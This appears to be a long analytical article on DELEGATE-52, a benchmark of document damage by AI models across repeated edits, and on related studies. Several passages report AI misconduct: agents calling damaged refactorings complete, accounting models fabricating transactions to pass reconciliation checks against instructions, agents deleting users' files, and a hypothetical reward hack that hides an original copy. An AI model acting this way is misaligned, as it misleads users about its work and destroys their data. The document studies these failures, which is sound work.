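Laban and colleagues see the rise from 14.7% to 71.5% in 16 months as a sign of rapid progress, but the progress was uneven. More than half of the gain came between the tested versions of GPT 4o and o1, which are less than a month apart. The o1 model was OpenAI's first to work through a problem at length before answering. That may not explain the jump, because GPT 4.1 doesn't do this and scored slightly higher. Scores hardly moved in the eight months after o1. GPT 5 preserved documents no better than o1 over a full relay, although it was a clear advance on many other tests. Scores then rose by 23 points in the seven months from GPT 5 to GPT 5.4.

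Such an uneven series is a poor basis for predictions. A straight line from GPT 4o to GPT 5.4 would have reached the 98% threshold in October 2026. But each further point will probably be harder to gain as the score approaches 100%, so it may be more sensible to look at how fast the losses shrink. From GPT 5.1 to GPT 5.4, the average loss fell from 39.5 to 28.5 points in just under four months. If it kept falling at the same proportional rate, it would reach two points, which is the 98% threshold, around September 2028, almost two years later than the straight line suggests.

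General capability has improved since then. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, an OpenAI model from September 2026 scores 166, compared with 159 for the one from 5 March. It is uncertain how much of that improvement carries over to document editing, since GPT 5 improved in general without getting better at preserving files.

Running the newer models through DELEGATE-52 would answer the question more directly, and anyone can do so because Laban and colleagues have published the benchmark. Publication also means that developers may have trained later models on the seed documents or the edit tasks, deliberately or not, which could inflate their scores. A high score for a newer model would be more convincing if researchers also checked how fully it had carried out the edits and tested it on files that have never been online.

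## What kinds of errors do the damage, and what makes them worse?

The average scores in DELEGATE-52 fall smoothly because each one combines hundreds of relays. A single relay goes through long stretches of almost no loss and then drops suddenly. These drops begin to show when the average covers fewer files. In the separate set of 50 relays that Laban and colleagues ran, GPT 5.4 averaged 81.4% after ten interactions and 71.8% after twelve. That fall of 9.6 points in one round trip is a total loss of 480 points across the 50 files, almost as much as if five intact files had vanished.

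### Critical failures

Laban and colleagues counted the relays with at least one critical failure, meaning a round trip that lowers the score by 10 points or more. They also calculated how much of each model's total loss came from such failures:

| Model | Relays affected by interaction 2 | By 12 | By 20 | Share of total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.5% | 32.1% | 38.1% | 86.3% |
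| Claude 4.6 Opus | 13.7% | 43.9% | 49.7% | 86.1% |
| GPT 5.4 | 13.9% | 47.2% | 55.2% | 80.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.5% | 53.1% | 61.3% | 87.2% |
| GPT 5 | 14.9% | 61.4% | 71.5% | 92.9% |
| GPT 4o | 77.2% | 96.0% | 96.4% | 95.7% |

GPT 5.4's share of 80.9% is the lowest of the 19 models, and the highest is 97.0%.

Critical failures lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's score by an average of 19.2 points across all its relays. Only 38.1% of the relays had any critical failures, so those relays must have lost about 50 points each to them (19.2 / 0.381). The other relays lost less than 5 points on average. Hardly any files score close to Gemini's final average of 80.9%, because most come back nearly intact and more than a third lose something like half their score. The same calculation gives about 48 points per affected relay for GPT 5.4 and 54 for Claude 4.6 Opus.

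Smaller drops lower every model's score by about the same amount, between 2.8 and 7.7 points per relay, while critical failures lower it by between 19.2 and 93.5. Almost all of the difference between good and bad models on this benchmark comes from how often a round trip has a critical failure and how large that failure is. The comparison slightly favors weak models, because a file that has already lost nearly everything can't go through many more small drops.

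According to Laban and colleagues, stronger models have critical failures later and in fewer interactions. A lower risk in every round trip would also produce that delay. Among Gemini relays with no earlier critical failure, about 6% had their first in each of the first six round trips, and about 2% in each of the last four. For GPT 5.4, the figures are about 10% and 4%. The risk falls at around the point where a typical environment, which has seven edit tasks, runs out of new ones. The files that reach that point without a critical failure are probably also less prone to one.

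The 10-point threshold is arbitrary, and Laban and colleagues don't report results for any other. A lower threshold could only raise the share of the loss that counts as critical. A higher one would reduce it, and how much depends on the size of the failures, which they typically put at 10 to 30 points or more. If critical failures occurred independently in Gemini's files, an affected relay would have about 1.2 of them on average, at about 41 points each. They probably cluster in fragile files, in which case an affected relay would have more of them and each would be smaller. A threshold of 15 points would probably change the critical share little, but one of 30 might change it substantially.

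A critical failure can also consist of several small errors. In the made-up ledger with 40 entries, if a wrong amount spoils its whole entry, four wrong amounts in one round trip lower the score by 10 points and count as a critical failure, while three lower it by 7.5 points and don't. Laban and colleagues reject the idea that models fail by "death by a thousand cuts", and they are right that the loss doesn't build up evenly over time. But a single bad round trip may contain dozens of small errors, such as 40 amounts converted at the wrong rate.

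In its later note, Microsoft calls the errors "sparse but consequential", which fits the scores. But changing the treasurer's payment from $48.20 to $42.80 would lower the score by at most 2.5 points. That error belongs to the small part of the score loss that critical failures don't explain, and Laban and colleagues don't report how common such errors are.

### Why losses grow more slowly than simple compounding predicts

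The simple rule that put GPT 5.4 at 56% after ten round trips assumes that each one preserves the same share of the document as the first. Applied to five models, it gives these predictions:

| Model | After 1 round trip | Predicted after 10 | Actual after 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 72% | 80.9% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 56% | 71.5% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5% | 41% | 48.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 39% | 64.1% |
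| Mistral Large 3 | 82.4% | 14% | 35.5% |

All five models end above the prediction, Kimi K2.5 by 25 points. GPT 5 comes closest to it, and halfway through the relay it scores slightly below, at 62.1% against a predicted 64%. GPT 5.4 matches the prediction for two round trips, then scores increasingly above it. It loses 5.7% of its score in the first round trip and 0.8% of what is left in the tenth.

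A damaged file has less left to lose, so its losses shrink in points. The rule already accounts for this because it takes a fixed share of whatever remains. The gap between prediction and result must therefore have another cause.

One cause is that some files are more fragile than others. Suppose half the files come through every round trip unharmed and the other half keep 88.6% of their score each time. The average after one round trip is 94.3%, the same as GPT 5.4's. After ten, the first half still score 100% and the second half about 30%, which averages 65%, compared with 56% if every file kept 94.3% each time. The fragile files lose the most in the early round trips, even though the model and the tasks stay the same throughout.

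The other cause is repetition. All four models that Laban and colleagues tested both ways lose far less when they repeat one task than when they alternate several:

| Model | Varied tasks, after 20 interactions | One repeated task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 66.9% | 87.1% |
| GPT 5.2 | 66.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT 5.1 | 56.8% | 77.4% |
| GPT 4.1 | 51.4% | 73.9% |

When the same task is repeated, GPT 5.4 loses 6.0 points in the first round trip and only 6.9 in the next nine combined. Many losses can happen only once. For example, if splitting a ledger by category mixes up the order of payments within a day, splitting it again can't lose that order a second time, but converting the ledger to another format could damage something else.

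A crude version of this idea, in which each of seven tasks does damage only the first time, predicts that GPT 5.4 would keep 0.943⁷, or about 66%. That is closer to the actual result of 71.5% than the 56% predicted by ten equal losses. The number of different tasks a model has performed on a file is therefore probably a better guide to the damage than the total number of edits.

### When errors breed errors

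In some long tasks, the opposite happens and models become less accurate as they go on. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested this with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. A model receives a list of common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. On every turn, it gets one of the words, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If the first two words are "apple" (17) and "table" (−40), the total after two turns is −23.

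If a model gets each step right with a constant probability p and never corrects itself, it gets t steps in a row right with probability pᵗ. Setting this equal to a target success rate s gives the number of steps the model can manage at that rate:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model with 98% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing about 35 steps without an error. At 99% accuracy that rises to 69 steps, and at 99.9% to 693. Small gains in accuracy therefore let a model work correctly for much longer, which is why Sinha and colleagues think short tests understate progress.

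The tested models did worse than the formula predicts. Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first step, but fewer than half of its attempts were still error-free after 15 turns. Its accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on.

Accuracy could have fallen because the conversation was getting longer or because the model was seeing its own wrong answers in it. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a mixture of right and wrong ones in chosen proportions, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With a history of only right answers, accuracy was still somewhat lower than at the start, so length mattered. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more wrong answers.

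Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 stayed almost perfectly accurate after 100 turns of correct history, but wrong answers in the history still lowered their accuracy. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They attribute it to language models learning to produce likely continuations, since the likely continuation of a record full of mistakes is another mistake. Versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering didn't show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Removing the history also helped models that don't reason first.

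A model in DELEGATE-52 receives the damaged file but not its own earlier replies. The absence of those replies may partly explain why its losses slow down while accuracy in the running-sum task got worse. It is an open question whether existing errors in a file lead the model to make more. Researchers could test this by planting a known number of errors in a seed document and measuring how much further damage the next round trip adds.

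The two tests also rank models differently. Sinha and colleagues measured how many additions a model could carry out in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432. But on DELEGATE-52, GPT-5 scores below Kimi K2.5 and well below the leaders. The ability to carry out many simple, uniform steps is evidently not enough for a model to reorganise a ledger without damaging it.

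### Missing entries and wrong ones

A file can lose points because elements are missing or because they are there but wrong. To separate deletion from corruption, Laban and colleagues use the element counts that their parsers supply. If the seed document has n_ref elements and the returned file has n_gen, then

coverage = min(n_gen / n_ref, 1)

deletion = 1 − coverage

corruption = coverage − s

where s is here the reconstruction score as a number from 0 to 1. The two parts add up to the total loss, 1 − s. Suppose a ledger had 40 entries, a model returns 36, and the score is 0.70. Coverage is 0.90, so deletion accounts for 0.10 of the loss and corruption for the other 0.20.

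The method is simple enough to apply to 38 of the 52 domains, but counting entries can misclassify the loss. A model that drops four entries and invents four others has full coverage, so the whole loss appears as corruption. If a stray character makes a file unreadable to the parser, the count may be zero and the loss appears as deletion, although all the text is still there. If a scoring function takes off 15 points when a tenth of the entries are missing, the extra five points count as corruption even though the model altered none of the remaining entries.

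Deletion accounts for 70% to 73% of the loss for GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, but 22% to 27% for Claude 4.6 Opus and Claude 4.6 Sonnet.

These are shares of very different totals. Applied to the final scores in the main experiment, they imply that GPT 4o loses about 60 points to deletion and 25 to corruption, while Claude 4.6 Opus loses about 7 and 20. The calculation is rough because the shares come from only some of the domains, but it suggests that better models have mostly stopped dropping content, while the amount they corrupt has fallen much less. These figures understate the progress on corruption, because GPT 4o deletes so much that its 25 points are well over half of the content it keeps, compared with about a fifth for Claude 4.6 Opus.

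Laban and colleagues also sorted individual failures under 11 labels and counted two of them, lost content and truncated output, as deletion. On this count, deletion makes up 28% of failures for Claude 4.6 Opus and 43% for GPT 4o, a much narrower range, probably because the method counts failures regardless of size and weak models delete a lot at once. The other nine labels, including hallucinated content, arithmetic errors, duplicates and skipped backward edits, count as corruption. Skipped backward edits fit that category poorly. If the second session doesn't convert a ledger back from euros, every amount differs from the seed document, but the accounts may still be sound in euros.

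Laban and colleagues suggest that deletion might be easier to notice than corruption because the document shrinks, whereas finding corruption takes careful review. VentureBeat's *Frontier AI models don't just delete document content* makes the same point more firmly. This is plausible for large losses, since anyone would notice half a ledger missing, and comparing entry counts before and after takes seconds. Wrong values are harder to isolate, particularly after an edit that was supposed to change every amount in the file.

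The evidence suggests that small losses, by contrast, are hard to notice. The Society of Actuaries (2008) lists omissions and errors of logic as the spreadsheet errors people are least likely to find. *AbsenceBench* (2025) found that AI models are also poor at telling what is missing from a text, and that the task gets harder when less is missing. According to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI reviewers for clinical notes, the models tested in *AbsenceBench* scored between 86% and 99.5% at finding insertions when they had both versions, but their scores dropped by an average of 56.9% on omissions. *AbsenceBench* favours the explanation that a model's attention works by looking at tokens, and missing text leaves no tokens to look at.

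In one of the clinical cases, an AI reviewer approved a note that omitted an important examination finding. A single payment missing from a ledger of 100 entries is the same kind of error. Nobody has tested whether people notice a missing payment more easily than one with two digits swapped, so the claim that corruption is harder to notice than omission is supported only by argument for now.

### Longer files and irrelevant ones

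To test the effect of length, Laban and colleagues took one domain from each of the five categories, such as accounting and calendars. For each, they prepared a document of about 10,000 tokens and cut it down to five smaller sizes, keeping the mix of entries the same. Six edit tasks per domain applied to every size, with no distractors. GPT 5.4 was the only model:

| Document size in tokens | After 2 interactions | After 20 |
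|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 97.3% | 91.4% |
| 2,000 | 98.4% | 89.9% |
| 4,000 | 94.1% | 79.0% |
| 6,000 | 98.7% | 72.3% |
| 8,000 | 94.1% | 67.4% |
| 10,000 | 90.1% | 59.9% |

Each entry is more likely to be damaged in a long file than in a short one. After 20 interactions, the share of content lost is almost five times as high at 10,000 tokens as at 1,000. Having more entries can't explain this alone, because the score measures the share of content that survives. If the risk per entry were fixed, long and short files would lose the same share. The treasurer might get better results by handing over one month at a time instead of a whole year, as long as the edit doesn't need the whole year at once.

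Laban and colleagues estimate that each additional 1,000 tokens lowers the score by about 0.7 points after one round trip and 3.6 after ten. They write that the damage "snowballs", but the extra damage accumulates without speeding up, since ten losses of 0.7 would total 7 points.

Each score in the table averages only five files, so a single ruined file can move it by up to 20 points. This is why 6,000 tokens can look safer than 4,000 after one round trip. The steady decline across all six sizes after 20 interactions is better evidence than any one comparison.

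For distractors, the evidence covers four models. Laban and colleagues repeated the relays without these files. After one round trip, this made little difference. GPT 5.4 gained 0.4 points and GPT 5.1 gained 3.3, while GPT 4.1 did 0.8 points worse. After 20 interactions, all four did better without distractors:

| Model | With distractors | Without | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 71.5% | 77.8% | 6.3 |
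| GPT 5.2 | 66.1% | 74.5% | 8.4 |
| GPT 5.1 | 60.5% | 67.0% | 6.5 |
| GPT 4.1 | 49.5% | 52.3% | 2.8 |

Many office systems search a company's files and give the model whatever looks relevant, so some of what it reads is always irrelevant. Laban told VentureBeat that single-step tests systematically underestimate the harm from imprecise searches. The GPT 5.4 figures support this, since a test that stopped after one round trip would have measured less than half a point of harm.

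The experiment can't show whether models confuse the distractors with the real document or perform worse on longer inputs. Testing with filler of the same length on an unrelated subject would help separate these explanations. Either way, distractors are a secondary cause, since GPT 5.4 still loses 22.2 of the original 28.5 points without them.

### Which edits and which files are hardest?

Laban and colleagues labelled each edit task with the operations it requires, such as sorting, classification or numerical reasoning, and compared the labels with GPT 5.2's scores in 14,973 single round trips. GPT 5.2 scored lowest on tasks that involve splitting and merging, followed by those that involve classification and knowledge of a format. It scored above average on tasks that change text in place or deal with references. They think global edits are harder because the model has to keep track of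 the whole document and can drop or misplace material. Splitting the Hack Club ledger by category is a global edit.

Tasks that involve splitting and merging tend to score lower, which makes sense, but the relationship is very weak. The correlation is −0.080, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. Splitting and merging therefore accounts for about 0.6% of the variation in scores (the square of the correlation). The number of operations in a task is also only weakly correlated with its score (−0.043), even though tasks with one operation average 94.0% and those with five average 82.6%. Only about 5% of tasks involve four or more operations.

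The large number of round trips also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The benchmark has 2,125 edit tasks, so there were about seven attempts per task, and repeating one task seven times provides much less evidence about splitting and merging in general than trying seven different tasks would.

The character of the document has a somewhat clearer effect. Laban and colleagues measured how repetitive each seed document is, by the share of its five-word sequences that occur more than once, and how closely it resembles prose, by the frequency of words such as "the" and "of". GPT 5.2 did better on repetitive files and worse on prose-like ones. Both effects have a Cohen's d of about 0.26, which means the average scores of the two groups differ by about 0.26 standard deviations. If the scores in both groups followed bell curves, a random file from the better group would score higher than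 a random file from the worse one about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

Again, this is one model after one round trip. Harsher scoring functions may also account for part of the gap. Prose can't be the main reason ledgers and family trees get damaged, because GPT 5.2 does better on the Creative & Media files, the most prose-like of the five categories, than on Structured Records.

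## Do tools and checking prevent the damage?

In the main DELEGATE-52 experiment, a model that had to change a few entries in a ledger also had to copy out all the others. A person with a text editor would change only those few entries, and many AI systems for programmers work the same way. If most of the damage comes from copying, giving models editing tools should prevent most of it.

### Rewriting a file or changing part of it

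Suppose a model makes a mistake in one of every 10,000 tokens it writes. If it writes a ledger of 4,000 tokens, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.9999^4000, or about 33%. If it writes only the 100 tokens that have to change, the chance is about 1%. The error rate here is made up, but shorter output carries less risk whatever the rate is.

Another danger of rewriting, according to Jayaraman (2026) in *How Coding Agents Edit Files*, is that models sometimes replace code in a long program with a comment such as "rest of code unchanged". Software that saves this output as the new file deletes the code that the comment replaced.

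With search-and-replace, the model supplies the exact old text and the new text, and ordinary software makes the substitution. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, rejects an edit unless the old text occurs in exactly one place. Nearly every entry in the treasurer's ledger contains `Assets:Checking`, so the model would have to quote enough of an entry to identify the right one. If it misquotes the old text, the software finds no match and leaves the file unchanged, so a copying mistake can damage the file only if it is in the new text.

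A patch lists the lines to remove and the lines to add. The standard format also includes line numbers and line counts. Models often get these wrong, and the software may then reject the patch. Some newer tools mark each line with a short code computed from its content and reject the edit if the file has changed since the model read it. That would stop an agent with an old version from overwriting a co-author's revision.

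A model can also write a script, a short program that makes the change. To split a ledger by category, a script can copy each entry unchanged into the right file, so the model never retypes an amount. But a mistake in a script affects every entry it applies to. A currency script that doesn't allow for commas might skip every payment of $1,000 or more.

None of these methods helps much when nearly everything in the file has to change, as when converting the Hack Club ledger to Beancount. With search-and-replace, the model would have to quote every old entry and write every new one, which takes about twice as much text as a plain rewrite. A script could do the conversion, but only if the model accounts for every variation in the file when writing it. No editing method corrects a wrong decision, such as putting a student workshop in the wrong category.

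### Four models with tools

To test whether tools help, Laban and colleagues ran the relays again with a basic harness, the software that gives a model its tools, files and working procedure. Four OpenAI models had five tools for reading files, writing files and running code, and up to 25 turns to carry out an instruction. In each turn, a model could use a tool, read the result and decide what to do next. All four did worse than without tools:

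| Model | After 2 interactions, without tools | With tools | After 20, without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 89.2% | 71.5% | 68.3% |
| GPT 5.2 | 92.7% | 90.7% | 66.1% | 63.4% |
| GPT 5.1 | 90.8% | 83.2% | 60.5% | 52.1% |
| GPT 4.1 | 88.9% | 84.4% | 49.5% | 40.4% |

The average difference after 20 interactions is about 6 points, but it is only about 3 points for GPT 5.4 and GPT 5.2. The evidence that tools failed to help these two models is therefore stronger than the evidence that tools did harm.

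GPT 5.4 does worse with tools only because of the first round trip, where it loses 5.1 points more with them than without. Over the next nine round trips, it loses 20.9 points with tools and 22.8 without. GPT 4.1's disadvantage with tools instead grows over the relay, from 4.5 points to 9.1.

Laban and colleagues offer three explanations, one of which is that tools lengthen the models' input. Models tend to do worse with long inputs, and with tools they took in two to five times as many input tokens as without, over an average of about eight to twelve tool calls per task. But a harness usually resends the whole conversation at every step, so a total over all steps would count the same text repeatedly. GPT 5.4 made 8.3 tool calls per task and took in 2.1 times as much input as in a single direct request. If that is a total over separate steps, the average step had only about a quarter as much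 input as the direct request, and long inputs would be a poor explanation.

Another explanation is that DELEGATE-52 leaves out tasks that a short program can complete, such as sorting a spreadsheet. Laban and colleagues argue that people wouldn't delegate such tasks to a language model. Still, a script could do most of the work in some of the benchmark's tasks, such as converting a ledger to euros.

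They also found that the models often ignored the advantage that tools offered and wrote out whole files anyway. Newer models did this less:

| Model | Edits by code alone | By writing files out | By both | Points lost with tools, after 20 interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 4.1 | 10% | 75% | 14% | 9.1 |
| GPT 5.1 | 15% | 81% | 4% | 8.4 |
| GPT 5.2 | 39% | 47% | 14% | 2.7 |
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 49% | 6% | 3.2 |

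Having tools hurt performance least for the two models that used code most. This may mean that tools will help once models use them well, but four models from one company are weak evidence, and the newer two are also better in other ways.

The results for GPT 5.4 cast some doubt on the idea that copying causes most of the damage. With tools, it produced about 40% fewer output tokens, so it must have copied less, but its score still fell. It also opened only 16% of the distractors, so its score might have come close to the 77.8% it reached after 20 interactions without any distractors or tools. Instead, it ended 9.5 points lower.

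A likely reason is that many large losses come from wrong decisions about things like which entries belong together or what a field means, and a script carries out those decisions without correcting them. Scoring edits made by code separately from those made by rewriting would help test this, although models may choose code for the easier tasks, which would skew the comparison.

### Was the harness too basic?

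Commercial agents often have more precise editing tools, automatic checks and procedures for particular kinds of work, so the result may reflect this harness more than tools in general.

Work on coding agents supports the objection. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) compared two configurations of one harness on three coding benchmarks, using the same model and tasks. One gave the model the full conversation, while the other shortened old tool results as the context window filled up and stepped in when the model repeated itself or got stuck. These differences alone changed how often the agent succeeded, and the study recommends evaluating a model and its harness as a single system. However, it measured completed tasks, so it doesn't show how much a better harness would protect the rest of a file.

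Laban and colleagues had already said in their paper that their harness was not an optimised agent system. Microsoft went further in its May 2026 note, warning against treating the harness as representative of production systems. It said these systems can reduce the damage with verification loops, tools for particular fields and software that coordinates the work, but it gave no scores for any of them. Microsoft's objection is a good reason not to conclude that tools are useless, but it doesn't show that the agents people use at work preserve documents any better.

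Researchers rerunning the benchmark with a stronger harness would have to hide any version history from the agent. Coding agents often have access to version control, software that keeps earlier versions of a file. In a round trip, an agent could respond to the backward instruction by retrieving the seed document from the history, and would score 100% without reversing anything. Real users would want to keep the history to undo bad edits. DELEGATE-52 can therefore test whether better tools reduce errors, but not how much version control limits the harm.

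Version control also shows which lines an edit has changed. This works well for small edits. If the treasurer asks for one new payee name and the comparison shows two changed lines, the second one stands out. After a conversion to euros, every entry has changed, so the comparison doesn't make a wrong amount any easier to find.

### Checks that can reject an edit

A verification loop tests each edit automatically and keeps it only if it passes. *From Blind Edits to Verified Repair* (2026) presents one for web pages that people with disabilities find hard to use. Software counts a page's accessibility faults, then prompts a model for changes to the code that controls the page's appearance. It applies the changes, counts again, and keeps them only if the total has fallen and no new type of fault has appeared. Otherwise, it restores the old page and tries again, for up to three attempts in total.

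To test the loop itself, the researchers replaced the model with simple programs. One always proposed harmful changes, and the loop rejected all 126 of them, leaving every page exactly as it had started. Another always proposed the right repair, and the loop repaired all 30 faulty pages. These results show that the loop can recognise changes that are plainly good or bad by its own count, but not how well it would work with a real model, which might remove a fault that the software counts while causing damage that it doesn't.

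The treasurer could use a similar loop to split the ledger by category. After the split, a program would add up each account across all the new files and compare the totals with those in the old ledger. If the model had changed both amounts of the $48.20 payment to $42.80, the tools account and the checking account would each be off by $5.40, and the loop would reject the edit even though the ledger still balances.

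But the totals would still be right if the model swapped the amounts of two office payments, or put the train tickets in the office file. The program would have to compare the entries one by one to catch the swap. Catching the misplaced tickets would require a rule about which accounts may appear in which file.

The euro conversion needs different rules. Rounding can change each amount by up to half a cent, so the total of 40 payments can be off by up to 20 cents without any mistake. A program that allows for this will also accept a payment that is wrong by 10 cents. Someone has to work out such rules for each kind of edit. A model could write them, but its checks may repeat any mistake it made in interpreting the instruction.

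A computer program's existing tests can often serve as the check. Refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does, resembles the edits in DELEGATE-52. *RefactorAssist and the Refactoring Reliability Gap* (2026) summarises work by Cordeiro, Noei and Zou on 10,000 pieces of code, each paired with its test, from ten open-source Java projects. About one in four refactorings by language models failed the tests. The researchers' system, RefactorAssist, first repairs common faults using fixed rules. An agent then revises the code repeatedly based on the test results. Errors that the tests don't detect can remain in the code.

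The original can also serve as the standard, much as the seed document does in a round trip. *Agentic Method for Deterministic Validation of Legacy Code Migration* (Lingamneni, 2026) applies this to programs translated into Java from COBOL, an old language still common in business. The method runs both versions on the same simulated inputs, and an ordinary program compares the results. An AI agent looks for new inputs that reach parts of the code that earlier ones missed.

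In three case studies, with programs of 430 to 4,114 lines, the Java version matched the COBOL version in every accepted test. On the one program that wasn't open source, the tests covered 91.9% of the branches, the alternative paths that a program can take, so they would have missed an error in the other 8%. Comparing the two versions also checks the forward edit directly, which a round trip can't do, but it requires running both, which isn't possible with a ledger or a family tree.

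### When a model checks the work

Where no automatic test exists, a user might ask a model to compare the new version with the old one. *Agent Refactor Reporting*, by assay, tested how well agents do this with code. The study began because a report had declared a large change to a company's software finished, although some of the old code was still in use.

The researchers took finished refactorings of the company's code and removed one check that affected how the program behaved. They gave agents the damaged version, along with a log of the session that had supposedly written and approved it. A hidden test failed until an agent restored the missing check. The results depended heavily on the kind of refactoring:

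| Refactoring | Sessions in which agents restored the check |
|---|---|
| Code moved to new files | 36 of 36 |
| Rewrite with one matching rule for each old check | 11 of 11 |
| Rewrite of 693 lines | 2 of 17 |
| Rewrite of 2,782 lines | 8 of 74 |

In the largest rewrite, agents restored the check in 8 of 51 sessions when it came from the old code. They restored it in none of 23 sessions when it belonged to a new fix, which presumably had no counterpart in the old code. Agents often reported that the damaged work was complete.

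In another case, agents failed in all 11 sessions and called the work complete in 10 of them. The researchers had limited which files the agents could edit, which made a correct repair impossible, so the failures are weak evidence against the agents. The ten wrong reports are harder to excuse, since an agent could have pointed out the missing check without repairing it.

One possible explanation is that agents compare old and new code piece by piece, which works only if each old piece has a visible counterpart. The 11 out of 11 result for the rewrite with matching rules fits this explanation, but assay acknowledges that the sessions don't isolate this factor. The rewrites also differ from the moves in length and difficulty.

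The study is small and self-published, and all the code comes from one company. The 74 sessions on the largest rewrite involved 12 models but only three different missing checks. The difference between 36 of 36 and 8 of 74 is too large to be due to chance, but other code might produce a smaller gap.

If the pattern holds for documents, checking by a model would work best on the edits that need it least. When the treasurer's ledger is divided into separate files, each old entry should still have one new entry to compare it with. Converting the ledger to fund accounting may split one payment into several entries, which would be harder to check. The treasurer could make that check easier by giving every entry a reference number and telling the model to keep it on each part.

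Other evidence suggests that models miss problems when they review their own edits. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Hu (2026) found that coding agents that audited their own changes identified only 36% of the unneeded code.

### The risk of write access

A model without tools can return a ruined ledger, but the original remains until someone replaces it. An agent with permission to write and delete files can destroy the original and other files.

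In *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* (6 November 2026), Tom's Hardware reports on William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago who asked Anthropic's Claude to renumber pages. The agent deleted a year of constitutional law lecture notes and the entire current syllabus. Baude made the story public as a warning about using AI for mundane tasks. The files survived because Dropbox still had them.

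In another case that seems to have ended worse, an agent with access to a production server deleted a TV show's finished season, and the show couldn't air, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*.

The two incidents show a kind of harm that the reconstruction score doesn't measure, the loss of unrelated files, but they are too few to show how often it happens. Better editing tools wouldn't necessarily prevent it. It is safer to let the agent work on a copy, in a folder that contains nothing else, and to keep a backup that the agent can't change.

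### Training models on round trips

Developers could also try to train models to preserve files better. Laban and colleagues suggest using the work environments for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high numerical reward. They point to cycle-consistency training, an existing method that rewards a system for getting back to its starting point. Round trips suit this method because the parsers and similarity functions make automatic rewards possible in fields such as genealogy and music notation.

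The simplest reward would be the reconstruction score itself:

R = sim(s, ŝ)

A model that returns the ledger unchanged in both sessions gets a reward of 1. GPT 5.4, which usually attempts the edit, would get an average of 0.943 for its first round trip. Training on this reward would therefore favour leaving the ledger unchanged over attempting the edit and occasionally making a mistake.

To avoid this, Laban and colleagues propose rewarding a model for following the instruction as well as for preserving the content. One way to combine the two is to multiply them:

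R = c(t) × sim(s, ŝ)

where c(t) measures, from 0 to 1, how fully the transformed document t carries out the forward instruction. A model that does nothing now earns 0. A model that converts 25 of 40 payments to euros and then converts them back might earn 0.625 instead of 1.

A hidden copy can defeat this rule too. Suppose the model converts the whole ledger to euros and adds the original dollar version in a comment at the end. The conversion is complete, so c(t) is 1. In the next session, the model deletes the euro version and keeps the copy, so the similarity is also 1. The model gets full marks without learning to convert anything back, and the treasurer gets a euro ledger that also contains the dollar version.

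A ban on extra material would be too strict, because many edit tasks in DELEGATE-52 ask for a separate record, such as `original_order.csv`. The reward would have to distinguish a list of section titles from a copy of the whole document. For each task, the developers could specify what the model may save and deduct points for anything else.

They would also need a reliable way to measure c(t). A language model could judge it, as GPT 5.4 did in the compliance analysis, but training would then reward any edit the judge accepts, including partial edits that look complete. The similarity functions carry the same risk, since training would not reward a model for preserving anything they don't measure.

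Repeated practice on the same 310 seed documents could also teach a model to reproduce them from memory. Developers can reduce this risk by training on new files, since each parser works for any file in its format. To find out whether training has taught careful editing in general, they would have to test the model on kinds of document it never practised on, and check the transformed files as well as the reconstructions.

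## What do other tests in accounting, software and record-keeping show?

DELEGATE-52 scores a file only after the model has undone its own edit, so it doesn't check the edited version the user wanted. Tests without a reversal can check that version, but they need another standard to judge it by, such as an accountant's books, a program's tests or a list of facts that experts expect in the answer. What counts as an error depends on the standard, so two tests can report similar percentages but measure quite different things.

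### Twelve months of bookkeeping

AccountingBench, which the New York company Penrose published in 2025, is the accounting test most like a relay. According to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025), it uses a year of financial data from a real software company with millions of dollars in revenue. The models have to close the books each month by recording and categorising transactions and checking that the balances agree with outside records such as bank statements. They build each month's books on their own earlier work. The test compares their results with a certified public accountant's figures for the same company.

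After the first month, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountant's. Every model's errors accumulated over the year, and overall balances drifted off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars.

Errors carry forward because one month's closing balances are the next month's opening balances. Suppose the treasurer's bank statement shows $4,000 at the end of January, but the ledger shows only $3,880 because the model missed a $120 donation. The model should look for the missing donation. If it instead invents $120 of "other income", the ledger matches the bank statement and January passes the check. In February, the model finds and enters the donation. The ledger is now $120 too high, so the model invents a $120 expense. The ledger balance matches the bank's in both months, but the accounts overstate both income and spending by $120.

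According to Penrose, confused models in the real test kept passing the monthly checks by inventing transactions or pulling in unrelated ones to make the numbers add up, even though it had explicitly told them not to. Its explanation is quoted in a discussion on frontpage, a mirror of the technology forum Hacker News. The models could write their own tools in Python, so difficulty with arithmetic can't have been the main problem.

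The accumulation of monthly errors explains part of the drift. If balances stayed the same size and each month added an error of 1% in the same direction, the total would be 12% after a year. If the direction were random, the errors would partly cancel out and typically come to about 3.5%. A gap of more than 15% therefore suggests that the errors mostly went in the same direction, or that they grew. Penrose's description supports growth, since models confused by earlier mistakes gave up on correcting them and made new ones. On DELEGATE-52, losses slowed instead. One difference is that a relay soon starts to repeat its edits, whereas a company's books have new transactions every month.

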